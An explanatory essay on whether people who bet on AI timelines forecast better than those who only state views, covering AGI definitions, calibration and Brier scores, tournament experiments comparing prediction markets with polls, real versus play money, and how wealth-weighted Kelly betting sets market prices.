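# Do people who bet on AI timelines forecast better than people who only state their views?

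## What would it take to show that someone is well calibrated about AI timelines?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach stated levels of ability. The best-known target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Dates for AGI come from surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms whose members submit probabilities, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

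Officials, investors and AI laboratories now plan around forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, so it matters whose forecasts deserve trust. A long-standing idea is that people who bet on a claim forecast better than people who only state a view, because bettors lose money when they are wrong. No known study has tested this directly on AI timelines. The evidence is indirect, and weighing it requires a clear idea of what a good forecasting record would look like.

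### A timeline is a set of probabilities

People tend to quote a timeline as a single year, but a full timeline gives a probability for every date and some probability that the event never happens. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 poll by the Forecasting Research Institute of LEAP, its standing panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

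Multiplying each of these by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The products are rough because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. So the headline year of 2050 is the even-odds date only for someone who assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Large surveys build the curve by combining many people's answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each researcher for each milestone. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The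 averaged curve may match no single respondent's view, so grading it tests the group's calibration rather than any one person's.

### What counts as AGI

The surveys mostly avoid the word AGI and use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term for the questionnaire described in their 2016 paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* because they wanted a phrase that would not tie them to any camp. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a "typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later regretted leaving "most" undefined.

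*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined HLMI more strictly than before, and Grace and her co-authors kept that definition in later surveys. It says HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone deploys them. On that definition, the 2023 survey's forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The older meaning is still in use, and Sarma and colleagues use both in the same review.

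A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the predicted event has happened. For the LEAP panel, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus instead requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, use a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari, score highly on a broad knowledge exam, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

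80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the Metaculus definition of AGI is both too strict and too loose. Because robotics lags behind, a system could automate most remote work and still fail the model-car test. A system could also pass all four tests without being able to carry out long projects or have a new scientific idea. Two people with the same view of the technology can therefore give different dates and both be right, and small changes in wording can move the answer by decades.

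### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated when the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. If she gave 70% to each of ten questions, and about seven have come true once all ten are resolved, she is calibrated at that level. Ten out of ten would suggest that she was too cautious, and four out of ten that she was too confident. The same count at 20%, 50% and 90% tests her calibration at those levels.

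Ten questions are weak evidence of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave ten events a 70% chance each, exactly seven would happen only about 27% of the time. Someone whose "70%" events happen half the time would still see seven or more come true about once in six attempts. With a hundred questions, the typical error from chance shrinks from about 14 percentage points to about 5, which is enough to tell 70% from 50% but only just enough to tell it from 60%. Even that assumes the questions are independent.

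Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether twenty AI milestones will arrive this year, and about 70% of such milestones usually do. Ana answers 70% every time, and fourteen arrive. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which milestones are more likely. Ben gives ten of the milestones 90%, and nine arrive. He gives the other ten 50%, and five arrive. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful because they separate the likelier milestones from the rest.

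The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, separates the two. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Fourteen of Ana's events happened and six did not, so her total is 4.2, and dividing by twenty gives her a score of 0.21. Ben's ten 90% forecasts add 0.9 and his ten 50% forecasts add 2.5, so his score is 3.4/20 = 0.17.

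Ana's and Ben's scores differ because Ben sorts likely events from unlikely ones and Ana does not. A Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a credit for this sorting, plus a term for how unpredictable the set of questions was. With a base rate of 70%, that last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Ana gets no credit and stays at 0.21, while Ben gets a credit of 0.04. Scores on two different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, because one set may have been easier.

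Brier scores are also easy to misread because papers use different scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gap between forecast and result for every possible outcome, so it counts the gap on a yes-or-no question twice, once for "yes" and once for "no". Some papers keep that version, on which scores run from 0 to 2. Others count the gap once, so scores run from 0 to 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second.

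### Ways of going on record

People risk the least on an AI forecast when they state it publicly or give it in a survey. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the October 2026 edition of his annual *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027" and no definition. In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), Lee (2026) doubts that anyone can score it. Benaich does grade himself each year, which is rare. Of his ten previous predictions, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Nobody grades survey respondents, and the 2016 survey offered them money for completing it, whatever they answered.

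A scored forecast is a probability that someone submits to a tournament or platform, which later grades it against the outcome. No money changes hands, but the forecaster can't reinterpret the forecast afterwards. The writer Benjamin Todd compares his own informal claims with his scored forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He judges that about three claims in his widely read March 2025 article were on track and "three or four" were too slow, but he can't settle the count because he didn't write them as forecasts. His later forecasts on the LEAP panel give a clear count, with three outcomes inside his stated ranges and two outside.

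Users on Manifold bet with play money, which they cannot cash out. One Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. In April 2026 the market's expected date was 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median from early that year. The gap can't be attributed to the play money, because Manifold displayed an expected value, and a small chance of a very late date raises an expected value much more than a median.

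Traders in a real-money market can lose their savings. In 2026, Polymarket ran a contract on what Anthropic's valuation would be when it went public, with about $319,000 traded. A share in the outcome "$1.50 to $1.75 trillion" cost 68.3 cents. It pays a dollar if the outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so buying it makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 68.3%. However, an AI company's valuation is only indirect evidence of what AI will be able to do.

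A personal wager usually requires the most from each person, because two named people must agree on the terms, the stakes and a judge. The odds show what each side believes. Someone who bets $300 against an opponent's $100 that an event will happen should expect to lose money on average if the event is less than 75% likely.

Forecasters with more money at stake don't always have more to lose. A well-known researcher who announces a date on stage may have more to lose than an anonymous trader with twenty dollars in a market. Different stakes also attract different people. A clean test of whether betting helps would therefore have the same kind of people answer the same questions on the same day, with only the stake varying, and would run until many of the questions had been settled.

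### Why nobody has a record on AGI itself

AGI is a single event, and no major platform has settled a question on it. Metaculus's two main questions were still open in July 2026, with median forecasts of September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the stricter version. Sarma and colleagues conclude that no one can yet evaluate a forecaster's record on AGI.

Even a settled question would reveal little about calibration. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts and superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave this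 a 1% chance and experts in the field 9%. If he does not affirm it, both groups will score almost perfectly, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he does, they will score 0.98 and 0.83, far worse than a forecast of 50%.

Short timelines can also be tested sooner than long ones. A forecast of 60% for AGI by the end of 2027 will soon be tested, while someone whose median is 2060 can go decades without a serious penalty, whether the forecast is good or bad.

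Every comparison therefore rests on intermediate milestones: benchmark scores, contest results and company revenue. There are many of these, they settle within a year or two, and most have a clear answer. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so anyone who gave a probability for it beforehand can be scored. But it is hard to measure how far each kind of milestone is from AGI.

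Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores rise. When researchers introduced MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and later models' scores were barely distinguishable. Sarma and colleagues add that developers may train towards a popular test or let its questions leak into the training data, so a high score need not mean a general ability. A forecaster who correctly predicted a benchmark score may therefore not have predicted how capable models would be in general.

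How good a forecaster looks can also depend on which milestones are graded. Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so his forecast was years too slow. But he was right, along with most forecasters, that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment.

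Misses on AI questions also tend to come in clusters. Todd attributes much of his underestimation of AI progress to one judgement. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. That judgement affected his forecasts for FrontierMath and for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark on which he expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026. It had reached 53% a year before that. Because the two errors share a cause, they carry little more information than one. A set of forty AI questions may therefore hold far fewer than forty independent tests, and the arithmetic for a hundred independent questions overstates how much a hundred AI questions can show.

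A forecaster can also score well by assuming that nothing will change. When the Forecasting Research Institute graded its 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and individual participants did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so the rule did well for much the same reason as Ana.

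Someone may forecast next year's benchmark results well and still misjudge when machines will do most cognitive work, because that depends on things no benchmark has yet tested, such as whether present methods will hit a limit. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks.

Forecasting well in other fields does not show that someone is well calibrated about AI timelines either. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, yet both have underestimated AI progress every year. He reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd wrote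 in October that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years.

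## Do people's bets predict better than the beliefs they state?

No one has run a test on AI questions in which only the stake varies, but researchers have run tests close to this on geopolitics and on which scientific findings will replicate. The argument for betting does not depend on the subject, so if it is right, bettors should forecast better in those fields too.

### Why a bet might be worth more than an opinion

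Supporters of betting think it makes people more honest and careful, it attracts those who know the most, and a market gives the best forecasters the most influence.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that a willingness to bet signals honest belief, because a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who means what he says. He was responding to the public editor of the New York Times, who had objected when the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the favourite for re-election, offered a critic a bet. Tabarrok even wanted the newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, pick the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election, so that Silver would have no reason to favour either candidate.

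Choosing the side at random removes the bias, but also most of the reward for accuracy. Suppose Silver says 75% when the true chance is 60%. A contract that pays $100 if Obama wins then costs $75 and is worth $60, so buying it loses $15 on average and selling it gains $15. If a coin toss decides whether Silver buys or sells, he breaks even on average, however wrong his number is. In an ordinary bet, an opponent can choose the side that makes Silver lose money on average.

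In a later post, *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that betting makes people think more carefully and speak more precisely, since two people can't bet until they agree on what would settle the matter. The economist Robin Hanson had complained in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) that academics earn rewards for telling a good story rather than for being right, and he proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions. In one imagined case, a market gives a 4% chance that the electron neutrino's mass exceeds a certain threshold. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and learns that the chance is at most 0.1%. It quietly bets against a high mass, then publishes its result and makes $400,000 as the price falls, whereas someone who did the same work before filling in a survey would earn nothing for it.

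A market also filters its participants. Hanson wrote in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007) that people who choose to correct a price are sure enough of their beliefs to risk money, and wise enough not to have lost too much on earlier bets. Among these traders, confident ones buy more and past winners have more to spend, so both move the price further. For this reason, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, did not require every trader to be rational, only those who make the marginal trade, which sets the price.

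Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. He compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, because people make them to express themselves and the sums are too small to matter to their finances. To learn what someone really thinks, he would look at how they spend their money and time. Tabarrok answered that few people have investments specific enough to reveal their views on most questions, and that even small bets change what people say. He conceded that a bet can mislead. The economist Noah Smith once arranged bets with two people so that he couldn't lose, and both of them thought him foolish.

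Wolfers and Zitzewitz write that no combination of polls or other information can improve on the price in a truly efficient market, though they doubt that any real market is that efficient. An experiment can check this prediction by asking traders what they think. If their answers improve on the price, the price has left out some information.

### When the same people bet and state a probability

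Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* They were part of the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research arm of the US intelligence community. They randomly assigned 535 people from a larger pool of volunteers to a prediction market. Traders had to state the probability of the event, from 0 to 100, before an order could go through. The market covered 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal before 2014, which stayed open for 102 days on average. For each question, the data therefore include both a market price and the beliefs the same traders stated when they placed their orders.

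The researchers scored the beliefs several times, adding one processing step each time. They had chosen the settings using data from an earlier year of the tournament, so they couldn't tune them to these results. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column of the table halves them to a 0 to 1 scale.

| What Dana and colleagues scored | Brier score (0 to 2) | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
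| Plain average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 | 0.142 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by each person's record | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.227 | 0.114 |

The market price was clearly more accurate than the plain average of people's stated forecasts, but much of that gap came from old answers rather than from betting, since discarding them closed about 60% of it. A price is always current, while an average of three months of answers includes opinions formed before the latest news.

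Next, the researchers gave more weight to people who had forecast well on the questions already settled. They assigned weights from 0.1 for the worst forecaster to 1 for the best, then raised them to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. A market does something similar when winners accumulate money and losers run out.

The last step was extremizing, which moves an average towards 0 or 1. This correction is used because random error pulls individual estimates towards the middle of the scale and because each person's estimate leaves out what the others know. The formula turned an average of p into p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), so 70% became about 84%. This made the beliefs slightly more accurate but did not improve the prices.

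The processed beliefs were slightly more accurate than the prices, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .15). It was equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. Averaging the price with the processed belief improved on the price alone, with much stronger evidence (p = .004), and the average beat the price on 85% of the questions. If the price had already contained everything the traders knew, adding their stated beliefs could not have helped. Dana and colleagues could not identify the missing information.

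Traders' bets often differed from their stated beliefs. The correlation between a trader's order price and stated probability was 0.66. In 16% of orders, traders accepted an expected loss, judging by their own stated probability. They did this most often when closing a position, apparently to lock in a gain. Traders with more accurate stated beliefs also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55. The ten busiest traders placed about a third of all orders.

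Prices predicted better just before a question closed, but beliefs predicted better when the answer was months away. When buyers and sellers closely agreed on price, the researchers' fitted line puts the crossover at about three months. All AI timelines are longer than that, though a line fitted to questions lasting months can't show what happens over ten years. Prices were also poorly calibrated early on. In the first half of a question's life, events priced at 41% to 50% happened only about a quarter of the time. The processed beliefs were also too high, but most prices were even higher, according to a corrected chart in the paper.

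All 535 people traded, so the experiment can't show whether betting made them think harder. If it did, their stated beliefs may have benefited too, and seeing the market price on the screen may also have improved them. The experiment tests only whether a market combines opinions better than any other method, and on these questions a fairly simple formula combined them about as well.

### When some people bet and others only answer

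Testing whether bettors forecast better than non-bettors requires a separate group that never trades. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market, an individual "prediction poll", or a poll in which teams worked together. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons of the same tournament. Traders competed on earnings. Poll members gave probabilities, which they could update, and competed on Brier scores. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that teams had up to 15 members and that the comparison left out superforecasters, whom the project had moved to a separate group.

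In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. Team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The polls led by most at the start of long questions, which agrees with what Dana and colleagues found among traders. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the polls' advantage at 10% to 20% fewer errors.

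His explanation for that advantage counts against part of the theory. Poll members who rated themselves expert on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly. Traders in a market are supposed to bet more when they know more than others, but Atanasov found in later work that they often misjudge when to do so. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, while a forecaster's record became a good guide after about twenty settled questions. Accurate forecasters also updated often and in small steps. The formula could use that habit immediately, whereas a market rewards it only once it has produced a profit.

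Because forecasters were assigned at random, the polls did not win simply because better forecasters chose them. But the winning poll also had teams, and the market did not. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, note that the organisers put great effort into their teams, and suspect that team members were more motivated than people trading alone. The result therefore shows that a well-run group of non-bettors can beat a market, but not that the same people would have done worse if they had also bet.

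Choosing the right people seems to matter more than whether they bet or state their beliefs. The Good Judgment Project won the tournament, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit its lead over the crowd's plain average to training against common biases, motivated teams and markets, elite teams of superforecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The superforecasters were the top 2% of several thousand participants, and according to Penn Today their combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, found that a small elite crowd beat a larger ordinary one whether its members traded in a market or answered team polls, while the market and the polls were statistically tied.

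### Would real money have changed the result?

One objection is that traders in the tournament markets weren't really betting. Dana and colleagues' traders each received a $250 gift card for trading on at least 25 questions, regardless of performance. They also competed for a place on a leaderboard and a chance to join the superforecasters. If fear of losing money makes people honest and careful, these markets provided little of that incentive. Atanasov conceded that real money and thousands of traders might have improved the market's performance.

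Trading for money did help a little when researchers predicted whether their peers' findings would replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would hold up when someone repeated the study. Participants first answered a survey, then traded tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money. The final market price was on the right side of 50% for 75 findings and the survey average for 68, a difference that could be chance (p = .29). But the average distance between forecast and outcome was significantly smaller for the market, at 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the survey (p = .0003).

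But that second measure favours bold forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects an average error of 0.48 if she says 60%, and only 0.40 if she says 100%. Market prices were bolder than the survey averages, so they did better on this measure whether or not the boldness was justified. A crude way of making the survey bolder, rounding each answer to yes or no and counting the votes, cut its error to 0.39, almost level with the market. The Brier score does not have this flaw. The means, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the market and 0.21 for the survey, on the 0 to 1 scale. So the market was better, but by less than the significance test suggests. It also had the advantage of coming after the survey, because traders had already thought about each finding and could then learn from one another's trades.

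Both methods were also too optimistic by about the same amount, so having money at stake did not correct the error. The market implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and the survey implied 61%, but only 49% did.

Strijbis and colleagues tested the objection on geopolitics with a real-money market in 2023 and 2024. Each trader received €10 at the start of each of three rounds, and the best trader won about €198. On about 25 forecasts matched with the polling platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, the market's Brier score was 0.046, better than the platforms' 0.073. The researchers warn against reading much into this, since the wording and deadlines did not always match and some questions were related. Six of the forecasts were about Argentina's 2023 presidential election, and those six account for nearly nine-tenths of the gap. The market gave the eventual winner, Javier Milei,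 a better chance than the platforms did, but that is only one election. People were also not randomly assigned to the market or the platforms, and traders could not lose their own savings because they were given their starting money.

A comparison with a larger market, however, favored forecasters with no money at risk over traders betting their own. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the tournament team, compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports an average Brier score of 0.135 for the superforecasters and 0.159 for Polymarket, with the superforecasters ahead on 76% of days. Good Judgment was evaluating its own product, and its 1,756 daily forecasts concern far fewer separate decisions, so they provide far fewer than 1,756 independent tests.

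Sports betting markets are large and old, yet *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that they predicted the results of thousands of American football games only very slightly better than opinion polls did. But fans see betting odds everywhere, which may have made the polls more accurate.

These tests provide little evidence about whether betting makes people more honest, because the tournament volunteers had no reason to misstate their beliefs. Tabarrok was writing about pundits, who may gain attention from a striking claim. Someone who announces a date for AGI while raising money for an AI company may also benefit from a striking claim. Betting might improve these people's forecasts more than it improved the volunteers', but nobody has measured this.

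### Combining opinions about AI

Most published AI timelines are plain averages or medians of survey answers, which give every respondent equal weight. This method was less accurate than market prices in both geopolitical experiments. A market could beat such a survey even if betting itself added nothing, because its price is more recent and gives more weight to people with good records.

Stated beliefs and market prices can differ greatly just because they date from different times. The estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 comes from researchers' answers in 2023. The difference between that date and a market price from late 2026 would reflect three years of news as well as any effect of betting. A fairer comparison would use answers and prices from the same week.

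A market's weighting of people by their track record is harder to copy with stated forecasts, because nobody has a track record on AGI. Researchers could use records on short-run AI questions instead, but only by assuming that the skill carries over. Markets rely on the same assumption whenever traders who grew rich on other questions have more influence on the price.

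## Does real money, or a larger stake, make a market more accurate?

Traders in those experiments bet play money or money the organisers gave them, so the results don't show whether people forecast better when they can lose their own. In studies that compared them, real-money and play-money markets were about equally accurate on team sports and films, but real-money markets did better on some other subjects. There is less reason to think that bigger bets help, and on one exchange the largest political trades are associated with the least reliable prices.

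### Real money against play money

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) argues that real money rewards traders for finding information but also gives more influence to people who inherited their wealth or earned it through some other skill. In a play-money market, traders can build wealth only by predicting well.

Between September and December 2003, two sites ran markets on the same 208 professional American football games. People bet real money on TradeSports, an Irish exchange, while NewsFutures was a free game that gave each new player a small sum of play money. Based on each site's last price before noon on the day of the game, the play-money prices had a Brier score of 0.218 and the real-money prices 0.219, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. In a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, the play-money prices ranked 11th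 after fourteen weeks and the real-money prices 12th.

NewsFutures let its richest players bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so its play money had some real value. Emile Servan-Schreiber ran the company, so he had an interest in showing that play money works. Football is also a poor test of what money adds, since the Las Vegas betting market predicted final scores only 3% more accurately than a statistical model with three parameters, according to *Prediction Without Markets*.

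Real money did show an advantage outside team sports in Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, as described in Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008), *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*. The real-money market was significantly more accurate than the play-money market on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and on a small mixed group of events that included politics, tennis and golf. The two markets did not differ significantly on baseball, basketball and hockey. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that play-money traders can look up bookmakers' odds on team games, whereas on other subjects well-informed people choose real-money markets, where they can profit from what they know. AI questions may fall in between, since traders can look up the Metaculus median even where no bookmaker offers odds.

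Gruca and colleagues then checked whether the advantage extends to films by comparing forecasts of the box-office takings of 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. Forecasts from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game, were off by 31% on average, and those from the Iowa Electronic Market, a real-money market run by the University of Iowa, by 41% (each error is a percentage of the midpoint between forecast and result). The difference could be chance (p = .067). But the Iowa market admitted only people with a university connection, and for about half of the films all the traders were students who had received $5 or $10 from the organisers, so the comparison is a weak test of how people bet their own savings.

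Comparing two platforms also mixes up the effect of money with every other difference between them. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) avoided this by studying iPredict, which listed both real-money and play-money contracts. Across all 44,169 trades, the play-money contracts were slightly more accurate, but not significantly so. Among contracts on the same events, the real-money ones were significantly more accurate. This is the best evidence in favour of real money, because the platform and the events were the same. The traders may still have differed, since people who know a subject well have more reason to choose the contracts that pay real money.

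### A play-money market with cash prizes

Servan-Schreiber now runs Hypermind, another play-money market. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), he analysed the 1,141 Hypermind markets that settled cleanly between May 2014 and July 2026. Every trader starts with the same amount of play money and gets no refill, so poor forecasters lose influence. The best traders share cash prizes of a few thousand euros a year, so traders can win money but risk only their time.

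He compared Hypermind with Polymarket and with Kalshi, a real-money exchange that US regulators license. For each market, he took the price halfway between its opening and its close. He sorted these prices into five-point bands and, for each band, measured the gap between the prices and the share of the events that happened. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points. The Brier scores are on the 0 to 1 scale.

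| Platform | Prices scored for calibration | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score, adjusted to Hypermind's mix of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 3,371 | 1.8 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket | 9,222 | 2.0 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi | 347,373 | 1.6 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Kalshi's calibration error depends heavily on prices between 45% and 50%, which made up about 88% of the total. Many of these came from short-lived contracts that resemble coin tosses. Excluding prices in that range lowers Kalshi's error to 0.7 points but raises Polymarket's to 2.6. Hypermind's error is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of its size, so its prices could be perfectly calibrated.

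The Brier scores favour Hypermind, but they come from different questions, and only 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets were similar enough to markets elsewhere to be included. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three platforms are in the same range. An opinion column in Jewish World Review reports a clearer advantage for Hypermind, which was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, both real-money markets, but that average covers only four cases.

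### How well calibrated are Polymarket and Kalshi?

Servan-Schreiber did not match the questions when he compared calibration, because he considers calibration a property of the platform. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), an independent study of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that calibration depends heavily on the subject. Kalshi's prices for sports and cryptocurrency contracts missed the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average, while its political prices missed by almost 12. Those prices were too close to 50%, and events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time. Polymarket's political prices had the same bias.

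About 70% of Hypermind's markets concern elections and geopolitics, where Le found that the real-money exchanges performed worst. Comparing markets on the same topics might therefore favour Hypermind more than the table does. The figures can't show whether it would, because Le counted every trade, weighted by size, while Servan-Schreiber took one price per market.

Contracts on unlikely outcomes are also overpriced. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, so a 5-cent contract was worth only about 2 cents. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias, and some evidence suggests that it is shrinking on Kalshi.

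Calibration also changes over a contract's life. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports games and found that prices were well calibrated midway through a contract's life but much less so near the end. Le found that prices more than a month before the answer is known tend to be too close to 50%. Servan-Schreiber's halfway point may therefore make some real-money prices look better than they would at other times. Le's study covers six subjects, none of them AI, so his corrections can't simply be applied to AI contracts.

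### What a larger stake does to the price

Many professional gamblers use the Kelly rule, which sets the share of their money to stake on each bet so that the money grows as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs m dollars, and a trader thinks the event has probability p. If p is higher than m, she stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of her money on the event. If p is lower, she stakes (m − p)/m of it against the event.

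Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that when every trader follows this rule, the price at which all the bets balance is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth:

price = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is trader i's probability and wᵢ is that trader's share of all the money in the market. Suppose Emma has $8,000 and puts the probability at 80%, while two other traders have $1,000 each and put it at 20% and 50%. Their beliefs average 50%, but the price is 0.1 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 71%.

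| Trader | Belief | Money | Bet at 71 cents | Money if the event happens | Money if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 20% | $1,000 | $718 against | $282 | $2,759 |
| Dina | 50% | $1,000 | $296 against | $704 | $1,724 |
| Emma | 80% | $8,000 | $2,483 for | $9,014 | $5,517 |

The result of the bet changes how much each trader's beliefs affect the next price. This happens even if each of the three gives the next event the same probability as the last one. The new price is 58% if the last event did not happen, because Emma has lost money to the other two, and 76% if it did. The market moves money between traders just as an ideal observer using Bayes' law, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, would move her trust between three advisers.

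Over many questions, this makes the price almost as accurate as the best trader's forecasts. Beygelzimer and her co-authors measured accuracy with a logarithmic penalty, which is larger the less probability a forecast gave to what happened. If the best trader starts with a tenth of the money, the market's total penalty can exceed hers by at most 2.3, however many questions there are. That is the penalty for giving a 10% chance to one event that then happens. The extra penalty per question is tiny over hundreds of questions but can be large over three or four.

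Traders can stake less than the rule recommends. If Emma doubts her judgement and stakes only a quarter of the recommended share, she influences the price as if she had $2,000, and the price falls to 57.5%. So a trader's influence depends on confidence as well as wealth, although the tournament research found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

The formula also depends on how people bet. Bürgi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Charles Manski in which each trader stakes everything on the side she prefers. In that model, when the price is 71 cents, the traders' average belief could be anywhere from 50% to 92%.

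### Money earned elsewhere

The formula gives a price of 71% whether Emma earned her $8,000 by forecasting well or brought it from a well-paid job. In the first case, her influence makes the price more accurate. In the second, the price is 71% only because one of three equally reliable people is rich.

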